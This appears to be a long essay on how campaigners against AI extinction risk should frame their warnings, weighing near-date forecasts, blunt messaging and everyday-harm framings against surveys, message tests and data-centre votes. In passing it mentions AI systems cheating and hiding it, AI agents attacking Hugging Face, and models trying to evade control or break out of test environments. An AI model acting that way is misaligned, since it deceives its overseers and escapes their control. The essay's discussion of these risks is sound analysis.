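Alexander could tell people under 50 that AI might kill them because Cotra's middle estimate was 30 years away. Some forecasters now give dates as early as next year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

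Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. That estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

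A larger panel gave much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert saw an 80% chance of this happening this century, with a middle estimate of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and its milestone differs from both of Lifland's. The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI was improving. The typical expert expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

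Even the panel's dates are soon enough to support Alexander's argument. If there is an 80% chance that such AI arrives this century, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes at all, then there is about a one in five chance that it arrives by 2039, which is within Herd's twenty years. A speaker who accepts either forecast can talk about the listener's own life and has little need to mention future generations to make the matter sound urgent.

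The drawback of giving a near date is that people can check it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, with one ending in which it destroys humanity. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the forecast as superintelligence by early 2028. That November the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year, and that its middle estimates were somewhat later. Readers can easily miss the difference. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and put most of the remaining 80% on later years. A scenario set in 2027 would then show the most likely year, but the event would probably not happen that year.

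Headlines can easily leave the difference out. Around the start of 2026, the team said that AI would probably learn to program autonomously in the early 2030s. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the expert with the grim forecast had changed his mind. The headline of Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* said that the end was coming later and AI would not destroy the world soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had written on X that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a little later still. Antena 3 quoted this in the article and explained that 2027 had been only the most likely date, but people who read only the headline had good reason to think that he was retreating from his forecast.

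In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change, but the sharp move to 2027 came less than three months later. Other forecasters followed a similar course. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* found that only one of the forecasters it tracked moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but people who see only the headlines may think the experts keep changing their story.

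The November forecast could easily produce another such headline. Even if it is right that the chance of AI outdoing top experts before 2028 is 35–65%, the chance that 2028 begins without such AI is also 35–65%. Some warnings concern even earlier dates. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier. If May passes without such a disaster, that won't prove Christiano wrong, since he gave only a chance, but opponents will be able to quote him and accuse the whole field of crying wolf.

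Nobody seems to have measured how much a missed date reduces trust, and the Romanian headlines show only how the press may report one. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill feared that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined because of the near danger would drift away, and those who had recruited them would get a bad reputation. An appeal to future generations avoids this problem because it is just as strong if AI arrives in 2060.

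Mowshowitz says a plan is bad unless it works both if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and if it arrives later. The same test works for a message. Herd's wording, "it might very well happen pretty soon", passes because it will still be defensible in 2028, but it will probably alarm fewer people than a specific date would.

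## Saying plainly that everyone could die

A cautious phrase like Herd's is easy to defend later, but Nate Soares thinks such caution has hurt campaigners more than it has helped them. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so loudly and often, perhaps especially if they work in AI policy.

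Soares argues that people are good at noticing embarrassment, so a speaker who brings up extinction apologetically teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. Treating it as a serious and fairly common worry is more likely to get a serious answer. He adds that nobody has to talk like a member of a fringe group, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers have said there is a real problem. If a listener is dismissive, the speaker can ask what the listener knows that these people don't. A well-informed sceptic could reply that the typical AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at only 5%, though that estimate still doesn't make extinction a fringe worry.

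Soares first told speakers to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". A commenter replied that this can backfire, because listeners who don't find the concerns obvious wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. Soares agreed that speakers should allow for what their listeners already think, and later reworded the sentence. The claim he finds obvious is a narrow one, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He thinks anyone can see that this is reckless. He would leave out the specialists' argument over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%.

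He uses "courage" to mean naming the problem, not being rude. A speaker can tell a senator that they don't have to agree, offer to explain the reasons later, and work with them where they do agree. He calls it cowardly when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists making biological weapons because that sounds more respectable. He says the same of someone who believes the danger is large but argues that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Another commenter pointed out that people constantly hear that argument for all sorts of things and have learned to ignore it.

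Soares would also say that the engineering framing can reassure people about the wrong thing. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he compared AI companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He said today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. A listener who hears about faults and repairs may conclude that people are safe because of the repairs.

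One reader who disagrees with Soares about much, including his book's title, still accepted the advice about shame. That reader would say with equal confidence that there is a real danger and that society should do more about it. But the reader took this as advice for people who have already decided to speak, on how to do it, and wasn't convinced that people should always speak up. Soares does think more people should, but his point about shame can't establish that. Another commenter, who leans towards the 25% figure, couldn't honestly say that AI development should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. If everyone took Soares's advice, the public would hear several different messages, only some of them like his.

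### What politicians made of it

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who was already more worried than they sounded. But this was one official, and people have suggested to Soares that politicians may only be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

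Soares disagrees about a larger case with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and ask for much tougher rules. They didn't, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker bill might have passed. Soares noticed that national politicians were talking about AI as an ordinary young industry. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Soares thinks the mild bill encouraged this, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners can detect the inconsistency.

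Soares admits that he and his friend each saw the same events as support for what they already believed. A commenter asked whom a tougher bill would have won over, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the mild one would surely have fought it too. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. This claim is weaker than it first appears, because bluntness might change what politicians talk about without getting a bill passed.

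Soares takes more encouragement from the advance praise for his book. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. They also approached people they had a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, and most gave a solid endorsement. The praise surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But famous strangers rarely answered, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar list of people, so we can't tell from the praise whether bluntness won them over.

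One critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that political staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had influenced politicians at least as much as the improvements had. The engineering framing relies mainly on the same stories, so his answer supports Englander's approach as much as his own.

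### The book

Yudkowsky had already tried a blunt message in early 2023, in a TIME article that MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes as "very candid". The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted a question at a White House press briefing. Around that time MIRI turned to warning the public, after two decades spent mainly on technical research.

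In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that they are not exaggerating for effect. Datta (2026), in a review also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that both had signed the 2023 statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but thought it a severe understatement. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, and they put a draft treaty on the book's website. This proposal matches the scale of the danger they describe, whereas Soares complained that SB 1047 was too small for it.

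The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views, according to a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025). Its endorsers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. By June 2026, the book was available in seven other languages.

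Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, while Tom Whipple of The Times in London found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Shariatmadari (2025) pointed out in his Guardian review, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, that many predictions of catastrophe, such as Y2K, have failed. He also recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that an overconfident, serial prophet of doom can still be right.

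The book's reach among people who don't read book reviews is harder to judge. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that strangers seemed more aware of it. Less than four months later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had moved on to using AI for work and children's parties. Neither gave a count of articles or conversations. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. Any later change in opinion would also be hard to credit to the book, because AI employees were giving public warnings too.

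### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares's survey comes closest to measuring how the blunt case affects listeners. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

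How far people moved depended on how much they had heard about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

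The one remaining person had heard nothing at all and also gave a higher estimate afterwards. All the groups began with similar estimates, so the experts had as much room to go up as anyone else. The simplest explanation is that some people had already heard the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have got more out of the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Only two experts changed their estimates, so this is little more than a guess.

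Respondents reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, which could have produced some of the pattern. People who were surprised by the talk might have been more likely to say they had known only a little beforehand, while those who were less surprised might have remembered knowing more.

Everyone surveyed had chosen to attend a lecture based on a book with that title. They were not typical even of Harvard, where only about 40% of undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same statement about global priorities. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 can't be matched to an answer to the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results overstate how persuasive it was. The study also had no control group. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in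 the result, though the paper does report that the experts moved in the other direction.

The biggest gap in the evidence for bluntness is that no second audience heard a gentler talk. Soares's talk was also short, and most of the event was a conversation that included counterarguments. Listeners may have trusted Soares more because they saw someone challenge him, just as Englander gains trust by raising the sceptics' points himself. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that the blunt case repels nearly every newcomer who is willing to come and listen.

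### Who might be put off

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander finds it suspicious that each side of this dispute says what it believes and also thinks its beliefs make the better publicity. He writes that people who favour gradual measures think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly.

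The moderates' main fear is polarisation. After Yudkowsky gave a TED talk in 2023, an admirer on LessWrong worried that he was a terrible choice as the public face of the cause. The admirer feared that people who disliked his manner would look for reasons to disagree, find some, and then be very hard to win back, and that if experts split into hostile camps, governments would have an excuse to do nothing. Other readers pointed out that the audience had given Yudkowsky a standing ovation, perhaps because he was so plainly sincere. One asked whether the admirer had compared him with anyone else. The admirer conceded that angry people might quote Yudkowsky partly because he was the loudest, but had not heard them quote other prominent advocates in the same way. The admirer also wondered whether Yudkowsky's condescension was the main problem, since the TED talk had much less of it than his other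 appearances.

If that is right, a speaker can be blunt about extinction without dividing people, provided they are respectful. MIRI concedes that journalists' reactions to the book were "often polarized", but the split has not obviously followed party lines. Soares has given an interview to *TAC Right Now*, from the right-wing magazine The American Conservative. In September 2026 the left-leaning outlet Zeteo published his essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), with a sceptic's reply to follow the next day. Soares also blames the mild SB 1047 for hardening opposition from Cruz, Vance and some leading Democrats, so a moderate message may polarise people too.

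A different worry is that people will find the story ridiculous. Steven Levy, reviewing the book for Wired, wrote that his gut feeling was that its scenarios were too bizarre to be true, although he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Some LessWrong writers have proposed a "mom test", in which writers consider whether their own mother would believe their account of how AI might kill everyone. To pass it, a writer would leave out engineered diseases, boiling oceans and machines that can talk anyone into anything, even if all of these are possible. A mother who doesn't already fear engineered diseases would have to accept that strange idea as well as the idea that AI might kill everyone.

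One participant thought this went too far, because biological weapons are a real weakness and British civil servants had taken the threat seriously when they raised it in 2023. Another would put human folly at the centre of the story, because most people can easily believe that greedy companies and frightened governments would hand factories and armies over to AI, and find that more natural than a machine that starts trouble by itself.

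The mom test conflicts with Soares's advice less than it seems to, because a speaker can leave out nanobots and still say that everyone could die. A commenter on his post imagined a scale of how futuristic a speaker sounds. At one end, the speaker warns of galaxies turning into paperclips and sounds mad. At the other, the speaker says only that AI companies should face the same scrutiny as vaccine makers, which doesn't tell listeners what the danger is. The commenter thought most advocates were much too close to the dull end. Listeners will still ask a blunt speaker how everyone could die, and the speaker needs an answer that passes the mom test.

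MIRI has made a small concession to readers who are not ready for the warning. Its new daily news channel, AI StopWatch, also covers jobs, privacy and robots. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the organization hopes this will make people who don't yet worry about extinction more willing to consider its views on the long-term risks.

Finally, people who believe the warning may despair. Yudkowsky gave them some reason to on 1 April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening claim that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful and insist that people can still prevent superintelligence. Soares told Exame that the first word of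 the title is "if" and that nobody has to build superintelligence. He asked people to read the title like a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. Perhaps a tree would catch the bus, but the sensible thing is to stop before arguing about the odds.

That is how people normally talk about cliffs, but it is a little softer than the book's claim, which is explicitly meant literally. Some sympathetic readers would prefer the softer version in print. One reader thought the claim was probably true and, in a LessWrong post also titled *Book Review*, rewrote it as "everyone (probably) dies".

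A newcomer who commented on Soares's post gave a more practical cause of despair, which is that ordinary people read something alarming about AI and can't see how to influence anything. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that, despite being very bad at organising, they had started a local chapter and had some effect on their representative's office. One reader can still do little to bring about an international treaty. Nobody asked the Harvard audience whether they felt hopeless afterwards, but psychologists have studied how frightening messages affect people in other fields.

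### A fair contest with the engineering framing

To find out which approach works better, researchers could have the same speaker record two talks of equal length, one blunt and one about engineering faults, and randomly assign people to watch one of them or something else about technology. They should ask everyone how likely extinction is, whether they would support a halt, and which issues matter most to them, and ask again a month later. Every group needs the same questions because Englander's listeners could agree with him and still think extinction very unlikely, so it would be unfair to compare their agreement with agreement that everyone might die.

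The average effect of a talk could hide the polarisation that critics fear. Suppose 1,000 people watch each talk. The engineering talk makes 100 of them more worried and 20 less worried, while the blunt talk makes 180 more worried and 130 less worried. The blunt talk persuades more people, but its net gain is 50, compared with 80 for the engineering talk, and it makes over six times as many people less worried. Which talk is better depends on whether a campaign needs committed supporters more than it needs to avoid creating opponents.

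Soares's point about shame concerns delivery, so it needs a separate comparison. An actor could read each talk twice, once confidently and once apologetically. If confidence helped both talks equally, speakers should stop apologising, but they would have no new reason to mention extinction. Researchers should also let some people choose which talk to watch, since a title like *Everyone Dies* may drive away some viewers and attract others who would ignore a talk on software faults.

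In December 2025 MIRI was looking for, among others, someone to measure which arguments work. Evidence that blunt warnings persuade less well might not change Yudkowsky's mind about giving them. Interviewed for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), he accepted that speaking bluntly might turn some people off, but said that someone "just has to say what's actually happening". Anyone who thinks the public has a right to hear the danger described as experts see it could agree with him even if gentler messages persuaded more people.

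## Starting from jobs, children and other harms people already feel

A parent who thinks chatbots and superintelligence are both dangerous may still write to a politician only about the chatbot, because it is already on their child's phone. Supporters of the concrete-harms framing would start with the chatbot too. The writers who make this case at length accept the extinction warning, but they doubt that it gets the public to act. They think governments won't restrict a rich industry unless voters push them.

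*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for starting from harms people already feel. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI, and the other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They point out that extinction warnings had been prominent in the three years since ChatGPT's release but had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press linked the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, to a chatbot.

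### Death, doubling and distance

Trippenbach and colleagues name three barriers to the extinction warning, starting with people's reluctance to think about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people reminded that they will die cling to their existing beliefs and play down whatever reminded them. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention but then makes them defensive.

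People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do a task that takes a person an hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. It will manage 8-hour tasks after one year, 64-hour tasks after two and 512-hour tasks after three. Someone who sees the first year's gain of 7 hours and expects the same gain every year will predict only 22-hour tasks after three years. A scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to that person, however carefully it is explained.

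The remaining barrier is that an AI takeover has no link to anyone's own life. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Most people have worried about a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them on AI. The part about death fits their own examples badly. The story that sent people searching for AI regulation was about a boy's death. They also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That explains why nuclear war felt real to viewers, but not why a film full of death didn't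 make them defensive.

A speaker may also struggle to overcome two of the barriers at once. Scott Alexander's line about "you and everyone you know" makes the danger personal, but only by reminding listeners that they could die.

### How worry about jobs could lead to rules on AI

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several things making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. The polling firm Blue Rose Research's *AI Is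 Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) similarly reports that American voters treat AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and that 79% worry that the government has no plan for workers whose whole industry AI replaces.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to turn these scattered worries into "policy demand". Parents complain about chatbots, office workers about redundancies and others about faked videos, until politicians feel they have to act. Their model is environmental policy, where separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. The resulting laws can cover more than the original complaints. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and legal power to test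 how a model responds to teenagers could later test whether it tries to evade control.

They admit this might not happen. Politicians could set an age limit for chatbots, take the credit and stop, so campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as a symptom of weak rules on AI in general.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), offers a British precedent. After a girl named Molly Russell died, her father drew attention to the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the material she saw. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The writer, a technology entrepreneur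 new to AI safety, thinks the Act survived because voters of all parties care about children.

This is a good example of one death leading to a broad and lasting law, but the law grew by covering more kinds of harmful content and more services that carry it. A rule on whether a company may train a dangerous model would be a much bigger step.

### What 1,063 Americans chose

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactics. Some messages described a risk, some told a story and some appealed to what other people think.

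Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers call this maximum difference scaling. The simplest score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as "most" 40 times and "least" 15 times, it scores +25.

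| Theme | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Messages that described a risk did especially well. |
| Children | Also high | The three messages did about equally well. |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people. |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive. |
| Mental health | Low | About zero without one unpopular message. |
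| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. |

According to the paper's opening summary, existential risk ranked last "across all demographics". This overstates the detailed results, in which it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults. Its poor showing in nearly every group is still striking.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

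People in this test compared 18 messages with each other, so the scores rank the messages but don't measure how many people each one would move to act, for example by signing a petition. The test also measured what people thought would make them act, and they can be wrong about that. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

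The quality of the messages also matters, because each theme's average depends on just three sentences. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance had little effect on its score. But one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same. Even a good one is harder to get across, because everybody already understands what losing a job means, while a takeover needs explaining.

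Trippenbach and colleagues also had a stake in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose strategy is to mobilise people over everyday harms, although the team wants to prevent catastrophe and so had no reason to play down the danger. The foundation's press release for its 2025 survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, already described the public as ready for action. Trippenbach and colleagues present the message test as confirming an argument they had built from other evidence, and people with that argument in mind chose the 18 messages.

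A later British experiment supports them on extinction but not on jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures. The American test had no environmental theme, so it couldn't measure the theme that scored highest in Britain.

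Both experiments took place before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the wave of publicity in September 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests that such events can matter a lot. In July and August 2026, Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The scripts began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposed rules.

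In July, the script made the step to catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most listeners hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious had changed other things between the rounds, including a line admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Still, this study comes closer than the other two to testing the whole strategy, because it followed listeners from the everyday harm to the extreme one. Conservatives who heard about familiar worries first did not find the extreme danger believable until the script included a real incident, something Englander's engineering framing would have supplied.

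Another finding gives more support to the concrete-harms framing. In July, people backed all six rules that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules it recommends include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch". If voters will support those anyway, campaigners may not need to convince them about extinction.

### The people most likely to act

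Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should focus on particular groups rather than try to reach everyone. In the Seismic survey, people marked where they stood between the opposed statements in each of 15 pairs. A statistical program combined answers that tended to go together, then sorted people with similar views into 20 groups. Seismic picked five groups that were unusually worried about AI and unusually willing to take civic action, and the paper concentrates on two of them.

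It estimates that the five countries have 20.2 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites". They are well educated, follow the news closely and protest more than most people. They use AI a lot and trust it more than others, but they are twice as likely as the average person to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, they linked this to a wider feeling that the rich were in control and they weren't.

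The 31.2 million "World Guardians" are somewhat older and better off. They vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change, and 60% of them think AI has too little regulation, the highest share of any group. They don't feel their own jobs are especially at risk, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

This second group, the World Guardians, counts against the theory that people act only on what affects their own lives. They are among the best prospects for a campaign, and much of what worries them will happen to other people. The paper reports that they think about existential risk, at least when it comes to AI making decisions in war and politics. A message about their own jobs might be the wrong one for them. The message test can't settle this, because it used different people and did not sort them into these groups.

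### Data centres on the ballot

Votes are better evidence than surveys of what people will act on. On 3 November 2026, communities in 10 American states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures were outright bans, but many applied only to sites above a certain level of electricity use, often 25 megawatts, or lasted only for a set time, such as 180 days. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

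The campaigns were mostly about bills, water and pollution. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that when he asked people on their doorsteps what was wrong in their lives, they nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. Residents, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures. One campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

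Polls from earlier in the year are consistent with this. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March that 71% opposed having an AI data center built locally, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Only 14% expressed general negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

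*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this energy with the campaign against AI extinction risk. PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition is much easier than joining a march. The townspeople also had a single building to oppose and a local council that could block it, whereas people worried about superintelligence have neither.

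Fortune (2026) reports that opposition has also spread to people who have no data centre near them. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but treat a data centre as a chance to judge the whole AI industry. In the institute's June survey of 3,200 people, close to 80% said that all five listed factors, including the development of AI, had influenced their view (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026)). Yet when opponents used their own words, the most common were "water", "resources" and "environment".

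These findings can all be true. Someone may dislike AI companies but give water as the reason for opposing their buildings, because water is something a planning committee can consider. But people can dislike an industry without fearing extinction. Talking Points Memo, writing about a September poll on extinction, described that fear and the opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels". The votes show that everyday harms can get people to the polls, but those voters may not want limits on superintelligence.

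### Winning the wrong rules

A campaign that starts from everyday harms may win policies that do nothing about loss of control. Retraining grants help people who lose their jobs, and age checks may protect children, but neither would stop a company from building a system it can't control.

The data centre votes are an example. Across the country, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*). The blogger Andy Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, argues that developers mostly build somewhere else. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year statewide ban would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if the blocked centres were never built elsewhere. Companies train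 their most powerful models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knows, no local ban has affected one. He thinks bans elsewhere would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without making the next model safer. He would think differently about a national ban combined with strict export controls.

Masley also fears that passing the wrong rules could make it harder to pass the right ones. If one candidate promises to ban data centres and another to regulate dangerous models, voters may think the first is tougher on AI. Once a politician has passed the ban, a second AI law may look unnecessary. Political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but their experiments can't show whether Masley is right.

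*We are fighting a shared battle*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, replies that the same companies are responsible for both kinds of harm and that broadly the same actions would reduce both. This argument is most convincing for rules about how companies behave. If a company must let outsiders inspect its models and pay for the damage those models do, it has a reason to be careful about every kind of damage. But auditors find only what they look for, so if a law requires them to check only how a chatbot talks to teenagers, they won't find out whether an agent can break out of a test environment.

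Protecting jobs can also conflict with reducing existential risk. If campaigners ask for a halt to AI development that would cause a recession, people who joined to protect their jobs have good reason to leave. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* predicts that a mass movement would simplify its demands until they were unworkable or misguided, and that it would muddle the policy debate.

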